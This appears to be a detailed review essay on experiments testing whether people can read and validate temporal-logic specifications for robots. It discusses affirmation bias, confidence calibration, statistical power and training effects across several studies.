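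The bias also makes accuracy a poor measure of how useful a human checker is. If 95 out of 100 specifications in a workplace are sound, a supervisor who approves all of them is right 95% of the time but misses all five that could cause harm. Participants had no idea how many specifications would be faulty. Real users would usually have some idea, and Siu and colleagues say it is unclear how that would interact with the bias.

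One proposed remedy is to show a person several specifications and ask which one is valid. A tendency to approve would matter less then, because the person could approve only one and would have to find a difference between them. The experiment did not test this remedy.

### Confidence, and the experts' confidence in particular

Poor accuracy would be less of a problem if people knew when they were likely to be wrong. A supervisor could then approve the specifications they were sure of and pass the others to someone else. This works only if people are noticeably less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

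Participants were slightly less confident in their incorrect answers than in their correct ones. Siu and colleagues averaged each participant's confidence over each set of answers, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.005) but tiny (d = 0.09). The test could detect such a small difference because it compared each person with themselves, which makes even a small shift detectable if it is consistent. The difference is too small to be of practical use for deciding which answers to double-check.

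Among the 49 people who were less familiar with formal methods, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was again small but detectable (d = 0.123). The 13 familiar people were very confident throughout, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. They were only slightly more accurate than the less familiar group, not enough to justify their greater confidence.

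Hurley and colleagues later overstated this result by saying that expertise "decouples accuracy from confidence". With 13 people, an experiment can easily miss a modest difference, and the corresponding difference among the other participants was so small that there was hardly any link between their confidence and accuracy to begin with. The safer conclusion is that the experts were much more confident without being much more accurate. A formal methods expert's approval is therefore not strong evidence just because the expert is confident.

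The experts do not seem to have been more suspicious, either. Siu and colleagues compared how often the two groups gave each of the three answers, regardless of correctness, and found no significant differences. The closest to significance was "no plan can satisfy it", with p = 0.025 against a threshold of 0.017, which is stricter than usual because they made three comparisons. Here too, with so few experts, they could have missed a real difference.

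### Are the three formats equally hard to read?

Siu told MIT News that accuracy was around 45% "regardless of the presentation type", but the experiment doesn't show that formula, English and tree are equally readable.

A non-significant result means that the data do not provide strong evidence of a difference. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that this can happen because there is no difference large enough to matter, or because there is one but the study had too few people or too much variation to detect it. An ordinary significance test cannot show which is the case.

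An equivalence test can. No statistical test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but a test can show that it is too small to matter. The common method, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets out for psychologists, is called "two one-sided tests". For English and raw formulas, it would go like this:

1. Before looking at the data, decide how small a difference in accuracy would be too small to matter, say 5 percentage points in either direction.
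2. Calculate each participant's accuracy with English and with formulas, and take the difference.
3. Test whether the data rule out an advantage of 5 points or more for English, and separately whether they rule out an advantage of 5 points or more for formulas.
4. Conclude that the formats are practically equivalent only if the data rule out both.

An equivalent method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the average difference and check whether the whole interval lies between -5 and +5. To claim that all three formats are equally readable, the experimenters would also have to run this check on English against the tree and the tree against the formula.

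The choice in step 1 requires judgment. English is easy to produce, so a gain of 5 points might be worth having, whereas a company that had to retrain its staff to read decision trees might want 15. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for choosing use the smallest effect they have a good chance of detecting with their sample.

For this experiment, that would be fairly large. Lakens gives sample sizes for tests with an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when there is truly no difference. If each person tries both formats, ruling out differences of 0.4 standard deviations takes 54 people, and ruling out 0.3 takes about 96. With 62 people, the limit is about 0.37. To convert this to percentage points, assume each participant saw about ten cases in each format. A person equally good with both would then still show a difference of about 22 points either way by chance, so 0.37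 standard deviations is about 8 points.

The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of confirming that two formats were within about 8 points of each other, but not much closer. If English really did improve accuracy by 5 points, an experiment of this size would detect the improvement slightly less than half the time. These are rough estimates, and the real limits are probably somewhat wider, because some people may benefit from a format that confuses others. Running the equivalence test would also require the accuracy for each format and how much the differences varied between participants, but the article reports only that the effect of format was not significant.

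The experiment does provide evidence against a large benefit from English. If participants had scored 60% with English, they would have had to average under 40% with the other two formats to score 45% overall, and a gap of more than 20 points would almost certainly have been significant. Siu and colleagues therefore have good reason to argue that unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole problem, since the English version had no symbols to forget and did not greatly improve scores.

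A plausible reason is that all three formats leave the reader to think of a plan that meets the conditions and still loses, which is the hardest part. In English, the flag example would be "At some time, blue is at the flag. At some time, blue is at home." As a tree, it would branch on whether blue is ever at the flag and then on whether blue is ever at home. These versions may be easier to take in than the formula, but they also leave out the robot that stops at the flag.

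The null result also covers only English that renders the formula line by line. It may not hold for a fluent paragraph or an explanation that points out what the rules leave open. Siu and colleagues also found no significant effect of depth or length, but they noticed a slight trend toward more errors on the more complex specifications and think stronger influences may have hidden a real effect. All of their specifications were short, so the result gives little evidence of how people would cope with one ten times as long.

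Hurley and colleagues left English translations out of their 2024 experiment, partly because the 2023 experiment had not shown that they help. That choice is defensible, but it means the comparison of formats still rests on one fairly small experiment.

### People liked the English version

After the test, participants rated how easy each format was to understand and to validate, and how confident they had felt with it. They tended to prefer the English version, though all the differences were small. Several wrote that it helped to see the meaning of the symbols spelled out, and that the English version was closer to natural language. Participants disagreed most about the trees, which some found the hardest of the three formats and others found the easiest, or at least easier than formulas.

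Participants preferred English, but they were not measurably more accurate with it. A company that asked its users which format they preferred would probably choose English, and might well believe that this made its robots' rules easier to check. There are still good reasons to choose English. People may give up sooner on a format they dislike, and many participants said the whole experiment was harder than they had expected.

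### Objections to the experiment

The participants may have had too little training, since most had first seen STL only minutes earlier and had answered only a few practice questions. Siu and colleagues accept that everyone was new to the task, including the experts, who usually work with specifications in other ways and rarely check them by hand. But they argue that most people who use robots won't have this training either, so specifications can be called interpretable only if people can understand them without it, or if the required training is stated. They suggest that practice in finding ways around rules, which auditors, quality inspectors and some lawyers get, might help more than practice in writing them.

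This reply is a good argument against the claim that formal specifications are inherently readable, which the experiment was designed to test. It is a much weaker argument that people with the right training could not read them, since only 13 participants knew formal methods and none had trained for this task.

The game is artificial, and Siu and colleagues say they do not treat their results as an estimate of how people would perform with real robots. The game should have been easier than real work in most respects, because the specifications were short, the red players never moved and the instructions spelled out the winning conditions. It may have been harder in one respect, because a warehouse worker knows from experience what tends to go wrong at work and might quickly think of a bad plan that a newcomer to a grid game would have to invent.

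The task was demanding because participants had to consider every plan that a specification allows. Siu and colleagues chose it because they considered it closer to an operator's real work. People without training can do well with a temporal-logic system when the task is less demanding. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that finds video clips of an AI agent, such as a simulated car on a highway. The user picks conditions from menus, for example that the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and at some point is no longer behind a car. The software turns these choices into a formula in a version of LTL for finite traces and shows clips that satisfy it. Amitai and colleagues report that laypeople could understand and formulate such queries.

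This is consistent with the 2023 result, because a person using the menus only has to know what kind of clip a query describes and can check their understanding by watching the clips. They don't have to work out whether every possible clip that matches the query would be acceptable. Together, the two findings suggest that people struggle less with temporal operators than with reasoning about everything a specification permits, but this is tentative because the systems differ in so many other ways.

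Low stakes are another possible explanation. A wrong answer cost 67 cents, whereas a wrong approval at work could injure someone or get the approver fired. Siu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing a version in which people lose money for mistakes. The payments may have affected the bias as well as people's effort. Approving a faulty specification cost the same as rejecting a sound one, so participants, unlike many real supervisors, had no financial reason to be especially suspicious.

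Some participants may also have stopped trying. In their experiment a year later, Hurley and colleagues identified eight people who had given up, mostly by how little time they had spent, and excluded them from the analysis. The 2023 article mentions no such step. If a few people answered "valid" every time to finish quickly, the affirmation bias would have looked larger than it was among those who tried.

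### Has anyone repeated it?

As of late 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication or detailed critique of the experiment. The closest is a 2024 experiment by Hurley and colleagues, from the same laboratory and with one author, Siu, in common. It used a different game and offered only two answers, valid or invalid, so its average accuracy of 65% should be compared with the 50% expected from guessing, not with the 45% from 2023.

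The 2024 experiment reproduced only some of the 2023 findings. Participants' confidence again did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the validity of a specification and familiarity with formal methods no longer had a significant effect on accuracy. The affirmation bias may depend on the details of the task. Two of the three groups in 2024 had to draw example plans before answering, which may have discouraged them from approving a specification too quickly. The non-significant results could also be another case of a small experiment missing a real effect, since each person judged only ten specifications and only seven people rated themselves as familiar with formal methods.

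## The 2024 experiment: does working through examples help?

If people approve faulty specifications because they stop at the first plan that works, working through several plans before answering might help. Hurley and colleagues tested this by having participants draw paths the robot could take under a specification and then judge whether the specification was valid. These participants were right 66% or 67% of the time, depending on whether software checked their paths, compared with 62% for people who drew nothing. The difference could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The paths also show some of the ways people go wrong.

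### Drawing before deciding

The idea comes from teaching, where "active learning" means that students do something with the material, such as solving problems or discussing it, instead of only listening. (In machine learning, the same phrase refers to software that chooses which examples it learns from.) Earlier research gave good reason to expect a benefit. Freeman, Eddy and colleagues (2014), in *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics*, combined studies of undergraduate courses and found that active learning raised scores on exams and similar tests by 0.47 standard deviations on average. That would move a student from the middle of a lecture class to about the 68th percentile.

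Hurley and colleagues set different requirements for the two possible answers:

- To answer "invalid", a participant had to draw one path that satisfied the specification but lost the game.
- To answer "valid", a participant had to draw three paths that satisfied the specification and won.

A single losing path makes a specification invalid, so drawing three winning paths proves very little, because a losing one may be among the many that nobody drew. If one in ten of the permitted paths loses, three paths picked at random will still all win 73% of the time. People also tend to draw sensible routes rather than random ones, and sensible routes are probably the most likely to win.

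The grid game is the one from the first example. Take the same board, with the robot at (1,1), the goal at (7,1) and the opponent at (4,1), and this specification, which is an illustration in the experiment's style:

```
EVENTUALLY (X = 7 AND Y = 1) from time 0 to time 30
AND
ALWAYS (NOT (X = 4 AND Y < 3)) from time 0 to time 30
```

The specification requires the robot to reach the goal and to stay out of the opponent's column in the bottom two rows. A participant might draw three detours, along rows 3, 4 and 5, and answer "valid" because all three satisfy the specification and win. But the robot could also move along the bottom row to (3,1), right beside the opponent, then climb to row 3 and continue to the goal. That path satisfies the specification but loses, so the specification is invalid.

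### Participants and procedure

Fifty-five adults completed the experiment, most of them from the same MIT volunteer pool as in 2023. They first watched videos, worked through a tutorial and answered practice questions. They then judged ten specifications, each paired with a map, and rated their confidence in every answer. They received $15 plus $2 for each correct answer. Someone who guessed at random would have earned about $25 on average, and someone with an average score would have earned about $28, so the bonus gave people little reason to persist with a hard question.

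The specifications had 43 to 97 symbols, with syntax trees three to five levels deep. Hurley and colleagues wrote the operators as words, as in the example above, so nobody had to remember what G meant, but they did not translate the specifications into sentences. They described every location by its coordinates, because a specification that could mention the distance to the opponent could repeat the rules of the game, which would make the task trivial. Participants therefore had to work out which squares the coordinates covered and compare them with the danger zone on the map.

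The control group read the specification and answered without a drawing tool, though some participants may have sketched paths on their scratch paper or traced them on the screen with a finger. Another group drew paths but wasn't told whether they satisfied the specification. In the feedback group, a program used runtime verification to check each path and refused to save any that broke the specification, giving a hint instead. After three failed attempts in a row, a participant could give up on the question and enter a guess, which counted as wrong.

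Four more people drew paths without feedback while explaining their thinking aloud. The experimenters recorded them and left them out of the statistics.

| | Control | Drawing, no feedback | Drawing with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 17 | 18 | 16 |
| Gave up and excluded | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | 62% ± 13% | 66% ± 16% | 67% ± 16% |
| Average time | 20 minutes | 36 minutes | 40 minutes |

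Participants counted as giving up if they averaged less than one minute per question in the control group, or less than two minutes in the drawing groups. Participants without feedback also counted as giving up if they drew nonsensically short paths, for example of fewer than three steps, on at least three questions. Participants with feedback also counted if they chose to give up on at least three questions.

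Excluding people who did not really try is reasonable, but the experimenters chose the criteria after looking at how participants had behaved. The share excluded also ranged from 24% of the control group to 6% of the feedback group. If people who rush tend to score badly, the exclusions probably raised the control group's average most, which would make drawing look less helpful than it was. The published accuracy figures leave these people out, so it is hard to tell how much difference this made.

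### Twice the time, about the same accuracy

All three groups did significantly better than the 50% expected from random guessing. Out of ten questions, the feedback group answered about half a question more correctly on average than the control group, and took twice as long. Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy of 60% to 70% unacceptable for most real uses of automated systems.

The statistics for the main comparison contain an error. To test whether the three averages differed by more than chance would produce, the experimenters calculated F, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The preprint, by Hurley and colleagues, gives F(2, 42) = 0.0804 and p = 0.453, but an F that small gives a p-value of about 0.92. A p-value of 0.453 would need an F of about 0.80, so the reported F may have a misplaced decimal point.

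The final NeurIPS version repeats both numbers. The "42" also implies 45 participants, but the groups add up to 43 after exclusions. Recalculating from the published averages, standard deviations and group sizes gives an F of about 0.4 and a p-value of about 0.66, which match neither printed figure. The difference is far from significant whichever number is right, so the error does not affect the conclusion.

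We also can't learn much from ten questions per person about who is good at this. If everyone had the same 65% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, which is the spread Hurley and colleagues report across all participants. So it is unsurprising that they found no significant effect of education, scientific background or familiarity with formal methods. In 2023, by contrast, scores varied more than twice as much as luck would explain.

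One pattern suggests that drawing may mainly help people with less technical experience. In the control group, people with more experience in science, technology, engineering or mathematics tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.60, and this relationship looked weaker in the drawing groups. The correlation was not statistically significant, because its p-value of 0.030 was above the threshold of 0.016 for three comparisons. The control group also had too few people with less technical experience to test whether drawing mainly helps them.

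### How large a benefit could the experiment have missed?

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a standard formula for comparing the averages of two groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual significance threshold, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

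`n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²`

where d is the difference in standard deviations. With 15 people per group, d comes out at 1.02. One standard deviation in this experiment was about 15 percentage points, so the experiment could reliably detect only a benefit of roughly 15 points. The control group had just 13 people after exclusions, which makes the true figure slightly higher. Combining the two drawing groups would lower it only to about 14.

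| True benefit of drawing | In standard deviations | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 1.0 | about 16 |
| 7 points, the average gain from active learning in college courses | 0.47 | about 70 |
| 5 points, the observed gain with feedback | 0.33 | about 140 |

If drawing paths helped as much as active learning does in an average college course, an experiment of this size would have had a little less than a one-in-four chance of detecting the benefit.

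Naqvi and colleagues warn that calculating power after the data are collected adds nothing to what the p-value shows about the result. A confidence interval is more useful. From the published figures, the 95% interval for the feedback group's advantage over the control group runs from about -6 to +16 percentage points. Drawing may therefore have reduced accuracy slightly, had no effect, or improved it considerably. A gain of ten points, well inside this range, would have eliminated about a quarter of the control group's errors. That could easily be worth 20 extra minutes when the rules govern a dangerous machine.

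However, we might expect a smaller benefit than in college courses, because everyone, including the control group, had already answered practice questions with the game instead of sitting through a lecture. In health professions education, differences between two active teaching methods are often 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, according to Naqvi and colleagues, and detecting a difference of 0.3 takes about 175 people per group.

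Participants also had only one session. Hurley and colleagues call for experiments with several sessions, because much of the research showing strong effects of active learning covers a semester or more. Studies of single sessions have had mixed results. In this experiment, participants did not become significantly more accurate as they worked through the ten questions.

The experiment also could not separate two possible benefits of drawing. Drawing might help someone judge the specification in front of them, as scratch paper helps with arithmetic, or it might teach them to read later specifications better. Participants in the drawing groups drew paths for every question, so their scores could reflect either benefit or both. Finding out whether they had learned anything lasting would require a final test in which nobody drew.

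### Why 65% is not an improvement on 45%

Average accuracy across the three groups was 65%, compared with 45% in the 2023 experiment by Siu and colleagues. The two tests differed in too many ways to conclude that people had got better at the task or that drawing had helped.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Three | Two |
| Expected from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Specifications per person | 30 | 10 |
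| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Specifications that no plan could satisfy | Some | None |
| Presentation | Formula, indented English or decision tree | Formula with the operators in words |
| Exclusions for giving up | None reported | Eight people |

Scores can be adjusted for the different number of answers by measuring how far people got from guessing toward a perfect score. The 2024 participants scored 65%, where guessing would give 50%, so they covered 30% of that distance. The 2023 participants scored 45%, where guessing would give 33%, so they covered about 18%. This suggests that the 2024 participants did somewhat better, even though their specifications were longer. But the adjustment is crude, because it assumes that people who don't know the answer guess evenly, and the 2023 participants leaned toward "valid". The 2024 game was also simpler, because the robot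 only had to reach a goal.

In any case, drawing cannot explain most of the gap, because the 2024 control group drew nothing and still scored 62%.

### Correct paths and wrong answers

The experimenters told participants to draw only paths that satisfied the specification, and such paths always existed. When participants got no feedback, 34% of their paths still violated it. Some missed a time limit by one step, others failed to satisfy whole parts of the specification, and a few were too short to be meaningful. A few of these faults probably reflect lack of effort, but many participants evidently struggled to tell whether one particular path follows the rules, which is an easier task than validation.

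Feedback largely solved that problem. The program rejected 108 of the 506 paths (21%) that the feedback group drew, but participants could try again. They gave up on only eight of 160 questions, and five people accounted for all eight. Even so, the feedback group scored only one point higher than the group without feedback. Counting guesses as wrong cannot have hidden much of a benefit, because even if half of those guesses would have been right, it lowered the group's score by three points at most.

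The experiment is too small to show that feedback has no effect on accuracy. But the result fits the view that checking a path is only part of the difficulty. The program could show participants whether the path they had drawn was allowed, but it could not show them paths they hadn't considered.

The same difficulty helps explain the experiment's oddest finding. When a specification was valid, participants who answered correctly were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it, as one would expect. But when a specification was invalid, those who answered incorrectly were more likely to have drawn such paths.

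In the example above, the person who drew detours along rows 3, 4 and 5 followed the specification perfectly but gave the wrong answer. Someone else might misread the second line and send the robot straight through the opponent at (4,1). The robot loses, so this person correctly answers "invalid", but the path doesn't support that answer because the specification forbids that square. Without feedback, the software would have accepted the path, and the person would have scored a point because of a misreading.

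Part of the pattern on valid specifications follows from the definition. No path that satisfies a valid specification can lose, so anyone who answers "invalid" and supports it with a losing path must have drawn one that violates the specification. The definition doesn't force the pattern on invalid specifications. There, a participant could draw a losing path that satisfies the specification and be right for a good reason, but the results suggest that too few did.

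The p-values for both patterns are below 0.0001, but they are probably too small because the analysis treats each response as a separate data point, even though many responses came from the same person. More importantly, some of the correct answers in the group without feedback relied on paths that the specification did not allow, so the group's 66% accuracy probably overstates how often its members understood why a specification failed.

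Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing may focus people too narrowly on some of the possible paths. The requirement for three winning paths could make this worse. A person who suspects that a specification is valid can meet the requirement by drawing three routes that confirm it, without ever trying to make the robot lose. A different rule, such as requiring several serious attempts at a losing path before anyone could answer "valid", would direct more effort to finding counterexamples, but the experiment did not test such a rule.

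### Confidence

The experimenters had also hoped that drawing would make people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Average confidence was about the same in all three groups, and it did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any of them. The group without feedback came closest to a significant difference, with a p-value of 0.040 against the threshold of 0.016. Hurley and colleagues call this promising, but one near-significant result among three small groups is weak evidence.

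People with more technical experience were more confident, whether or not they were right. The correlation between experience and confidence was 0.32 for correct answers and 0.53 for incorrect ones. Hurley and colleagues write that better performance supports this confidence, but their own analysis found no significant effect of technical background on accuracy. The correlation was also stronger for incorrect answers, which is the opposite of what a supervisor would want from an experienced checker.

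### What participants said about the task

After the test, 14 people described being confused or frustrated. One called the task "a little complicated for me", while others used words such as "overwhelming" and "mind boggling". Eight of the 14 had drawn paths without feedback, five were in the control group, and only one had received feedback. This suggests that checking people's paths makes the work less frustrating, even if it doesn't make them more accurate. Hurley and colleagues think the hints and the small successes of saving a path may have helped.

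Seven people had trouble with how the specifications were written, and four of them mentioned nesting. The hardest specification, which only 32% judged correctly, contained a NOT. But other specifications with a NOT, which were at most as long and as deeply nested, had typical scores, so the NOT alone does not explain the difficulty.

Some participants also described good strategies. Six people separated the two requirements of the game, avoiding the opponent and reaching the goal. One explained, "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If this imaginary robot could find no way to get tagged, the participant then checked whether it could reach the goal within 30 steps.

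This is close to what validation requires, because it looks for ways the robot could lose while still obeying the specification. A reader who did this with the example above would soon try sending the robot to (3,1), the closest square to the opponent that the rules allow along the bottom row. The final check, at least as the participant worded it, is too weak, because a robot that can reach the goal in time may also be free to wait until it is too late.

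### Showing people the edge cases

Hurley and colleagues conclude that validation mostly means finding edge cases, which are behaviors that meet the requirements but defeat their purpose. Like Siu and colleagues, they suggest training people to look for these. They also suggest having software find the edge cases and show them to the person.

Hurley and colleagues propose showing people a varied set of paths that only just satisfy the specification. Their proposal relies on STL's robustness score, which measures the margin by which a path satisfies a formula. For the requirement `G_[0,T] (dist_opp > 1)`, a program subtracts 1 from the distance to the opponent at every step and keeps the smallest result. A detour along row 3 comes within two spaces of the opponent and scores 1. A detour along row 5 never comes closer than three spaces and scores 2.

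This should work well when someone has set a limit slightly wrong. For example, if an engineer writes `dist_opp > 0` instead of `dist_opp > 1`, the lowest-scoring paths would pass right beside the opponent, and a person who saw one would probably notice the danger.

Searching for examples with low robustness scores is less promising when the specification leaves out a requirement. If the specification is only `F_[0,T] (dist_goal < 1)`, every path that reaches the goal in time gets the same score of 1, whether it avoids the opponent or runs into it. The search would therefore not favor the dangerous path. The person might still see one if the set of examples was varied enough, but robustness would not have helped to find it.

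Even an imperfect selection of machine-made edge cases could be useful, because recognizing a bad path is probably easier than inventing one. The 2024 experiment didn't test this, since no participant saw such cases. Other software already divides the work in a similar way, including the system in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), which generates traces that some candidate formulas allow and others rule out, then has a person accept or reject them.

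## Readers trained in formal notation

Most participants in the two game experiments had learned the notation only minutes before the test, so robot users might do much better with more training. Other researchers have tested people who had studied formal notation for weeks or years. These readers judged single cases well, and the better-trained groups generally scored higher. But the readers had more trouble working out what a specification leaves open, which is what someone approving a robot's rules most needs to do.

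### Years of experience with Z

Z is a language for specifying software. A Z specification lists the data a program holds and describes how each operation changes that data from one state to the next, whereas LTL describes whole sequences of states. *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1998) describes four experiments with 120 people who knew Z. They had used it for 4.6 years on average, and 110 of them had studied formal logic.

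In one experiment, 40 of these people drew conclusions from "if" rules. One rule came from a control program for a nuclear reactor:

`coolertemp > Maxtemp  ⇒  ¬(reactor_status! = Ok)`

Under the rule, the program must not report that the reactor is OK if the temperature is above the maximum. Participants learned that the reported status was not OK and chose one of four statements about the temperature. Nothing follows about the temperature, because the rule allows the status to be bad for other reasons, though it is tempting to conclude that the temperature was too high.

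| Given "if p, then q" and the fact that... | Correct conclusion | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| p is true | q is true | 98% |
| p is false | nothing follows | 85% |
| q is false | p is false | 83% |
| q is true | nothing follows | 73% |

The article lists the 85% and the 73% in the opposite order, probably by mistake, because its discussion describes the last inference as the hardest and its statistical model fits the percentages closely only in the order given here.

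These are good scores, since guessing would earn 25%. Vinter and colleagues found that the errors closely resembled those psychologists had seen when ordinary people reasoned in everyday language. In conversation, "I'll call if I'm going to be late" suggests that a call means the speaker will be late. Years of using Z had not fully removed the habit of reading rules this way.

The same habit could mislead someone reading a robot's rules. For example, `G (battery_low ⇒ at_charger)` requires the robot to be at the charger whenever its battery is low. A reader who reverses the rule will expect the robot to be there only when its battery is low, but the rule also allows it to be there at other times.

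A second trained reader may not catch such a mistake. In a pilot study, every participant made the same error when translating a simple piece of Z into English, and Vinter and colleagues warn that peer review can miss errors that reviewers share.

### What experience predicted

In the experiment on "if" rules, accuracy correlated with years of Z experience (0.41) and with participants' ratings of their own expertise (0.45). Each accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in accuracy. Siu and colleagues, who also draw on Vinter's doctoral thesis, report that years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did, and that short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

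It is hard to know how much of this correlation comes from learning, because people who reason well about formal notation may be more likely to keep working with it. The benefit also seems to level off. In the statistical model, self-described novices did much worse than experts, but people who called themselves proficient did about as well as experts.

The model also suggests that rewriting a rule can help as much as training its reader. One of the article's examples, stripped of meaningful names, is the rule `p ≠ q ⇒ r = m2`, where r can only be m1 or m2. A reader told that r is m1 must work backward to conclude that p equals q. The published coefficients give a novice about a 60% chance of getting this right and an expert about 90%. Rewriting the rule as the equivalent `r = m1 ⇒ p = q` raises the novice's predicted chance to about 93%. The model explains only 18% of the variation in answers,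 so these exact predictions deserve little weight, but rewriting one rule takes much less work than training everyone who might read it.

Meaningful names helped in this experiment. People who saw realistic content answered 90% correctly, compared with 79% for those who saw colors and shapes. But on many tasks in the other experiments, the group with abstract content did better. Siu and colleagues explain that realistic content led people to reason informally about the real thing instead of the specification. A name like `at_charger` may therefore make a rule easier to follow but also encourage the reader to assume things the rule doesn't require.

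### Students after two months of Z

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Formal Specification Comprehension*. They tested 25 students about two months into an optional university course on Z. The students had already passed courses in programming and software engineering and worked without time pressure. Each multiple-choice question gave a small specification and some input, and the students chose the result.

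| What the questions tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Mathematical symbols | 89% |
| Implications ("if" rules) | 79% |
| Operations that do not cover every situation | 63% |

Scores fell as the questions required more reasoning about the specification as a whole. Within the middle category, students got 83% right when there was a single implication, but 66% when one implication contained another. Siu and colleagues describe the symbol questions as tests of simple recognition, which is a little unfair because students also had to apply the symbols to the input. But these questions did require the least reasoning about cases that the specification left out.

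The lowest score is the most relevant to robots. Suppose an operation specifies only that if the battery is low, the destination becomes the charger. When the battery is not low, a programmer would expect the destination to stay the same, because program variables keep their values until something changes them. In Z, a variable that the operation leaves unconstrained can take any value, so the robot could head anywhere. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think their students treated the specifications like programs. They advise specification writers to state what an operation does in every situation, which again changes the specification instead of the reader. The whole test had only 14 questions, however, so one or two awkward ones could have lowered this score considerably, and Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer mention one example that caused problems.

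Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer conclude that modest training is enough to understand specifications, and that the findings of Vinter and colleagues do not necessarily hold. Yet the two studies' results are very similar. The students scored 83% on single implications, close to the average of about 85% in the earlier experiment. The researchers disagree mostly about whether that is good enough, which depends on the consequences of a reader's mistake.

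### Judging one trace in LTL

LTL is closer to what robot planners use. In a 2022 study, Greenman and colleagues showed people an LTL formula about three colored lights or three features of a locomotive, along with a trace of five states, the last of which repeats forever. Participants then answered whether the trace satisfied the formula, so guessing would be right half the time.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested more groups in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024). Some of these groups judged traces that end, using a version of LTL for finite traces.

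| Study | Readers | Preparation | Traces judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57 students in an applied logic course | Four lectures, a lab and two assignments | about 88% |
| 2022 | 11 students from a later year, thinking aloud | Similar | about 86% |
| 2022 | 29 researchers | Previous exposure to LTL | about 97% |
| 2024 | 31 students in an embedded systems course | Textbook only | 73% |
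| 2024 | 24 students in the same course | Textbook and one lecture | 80% |
| 2024 | 40 students in a course on self-programming agents | Lectures and an earlier LTL exercise | 97% to 98% |
| 2024 | 24 researchers, mostly from a symposium on finite-trace logic | Research experience | 92% |

The 2022 percentages are estimates. The article gives no overall accuracy, but it classifies 64 errors among 513 answers from the first group, 14 among 99 from the second and 4 among 116 from the researchers.

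The scores are fairly good evidence that people can learn to judge traces. Students who had had four lectures and several exercises scored about eight points higher on almost the same nine questions than students who had had one lecture, although the two groups were taking different courses. The rise from 73% to 80% within the embedded systems course is harder to interpret because the second test was different and seven fewer people completed it. Students could skip some homework, so the less confident ones may have dropped out. The symposium researchers probably scored below the specialist students partly because many had only 15 minutes for the whole questionnaire.

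### Why mismatches were harder

Siu and colleagues reanalyzed the 2022 answers to see whether trained readers shared the affirmation bias of their own participants. They separated traces that satisfied the formula ("matches") from traces that did not ("mismatches"). People gave significantly more right answers than wrong ones in all but one comparison, which involved mismatches. In the group of 57 students, right and wrong answers also overlapped more for mismatches than for matches. Siu and colleagues see a parallel to the bias in their own experiment.

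The extra trouble with mismatches may come largely from one misunderstood operator, which is a simpler explanation than a general tendency to say yes. Of the 78 errors that Greenman and colleagues classified in the two student groups, 38 came from readers who thought that "red until blue" can be true even if blue never comes on. Anyone who believes this will accept some traces that the formula rejects. A lesson on "until" could correct this misunderstanding, but if people also approve specifications because they stop looking too soon, the lesson would not help with that.

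### From one trace to every trace

A score of 97% on traces is consistent with the 45% and 65% averages in the game experiments, because the tasks are so different that one person could easily produce both kinds of score.

A reader can judge whether a trace satisfies a formula by mechanically checking each part of the formula at each state, but to validate a specification, the reader also has to think of traces that nobody has supplied.

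Take a rule for a delivery robot:

`G (pickup ⇒ F deliver)`

Suppose a rule requires every pickup to have a delivery at the same time or later. A trained reader will correctly accept the trace "pick up, deliver, wait", and will probably also accept "pick up, pick up, deliver, wait", because a delivery follows both pickups. If the robot delivers one parcel at a time, the second trace leaves a parcel undelivered, so the rule is too weak for a robot that must deliver everything. A reader who would judge both traces correctly could still approve the rule because they never thought of the second trace.

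Learning to judge traces still helps, because someone who misjudges them will have trouble recognizing a bad one. But it is only part of the skill, which may be why software that checked people's paths made little difference to their scores in the 2024 game experiment. The 13 people in the 2023 game who knew formal methods also did only slightly better than the others.

### Does practice with the LTL Tutor help?

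Lectures may not be the best way to teach even the simpler skill. Greenman and colleagues note that direct instruction alone rarely overcomes misconceptions and that more active learning is likelier to work. Several of the same researchers have since built a free website for such practice. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, describe how it works:

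1. The software generates a formula, favoring operators that the learner seems to misunderstand.
2. It makes wrong answers by altering the formula in ways that match common misunderstandings. For "whenever the engine is on, the headlight will be on then or later", the correct formula is `G (e ⇒ F h)`. One wrong answer is `e ⇒ F h`, which applies only if the engine is on in the first state.
3. The learner chooses the formula that matches an English sentence, or judges whether a trace satisfies a formula.
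4. After a mistake, the software shows a concrete example of what went wrong. Once the learner has made at least five mistakes, it also explains the most likely misunderstanding behind them.

By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, roughly nine each, and got 23% of them wrong. Prasad and colleagues report no tests before and after practice and no comparison group, so these figures don't show whether people improved. The overall error rate is also a poor measure of learning because the software keeps steering people toward what they find hard.

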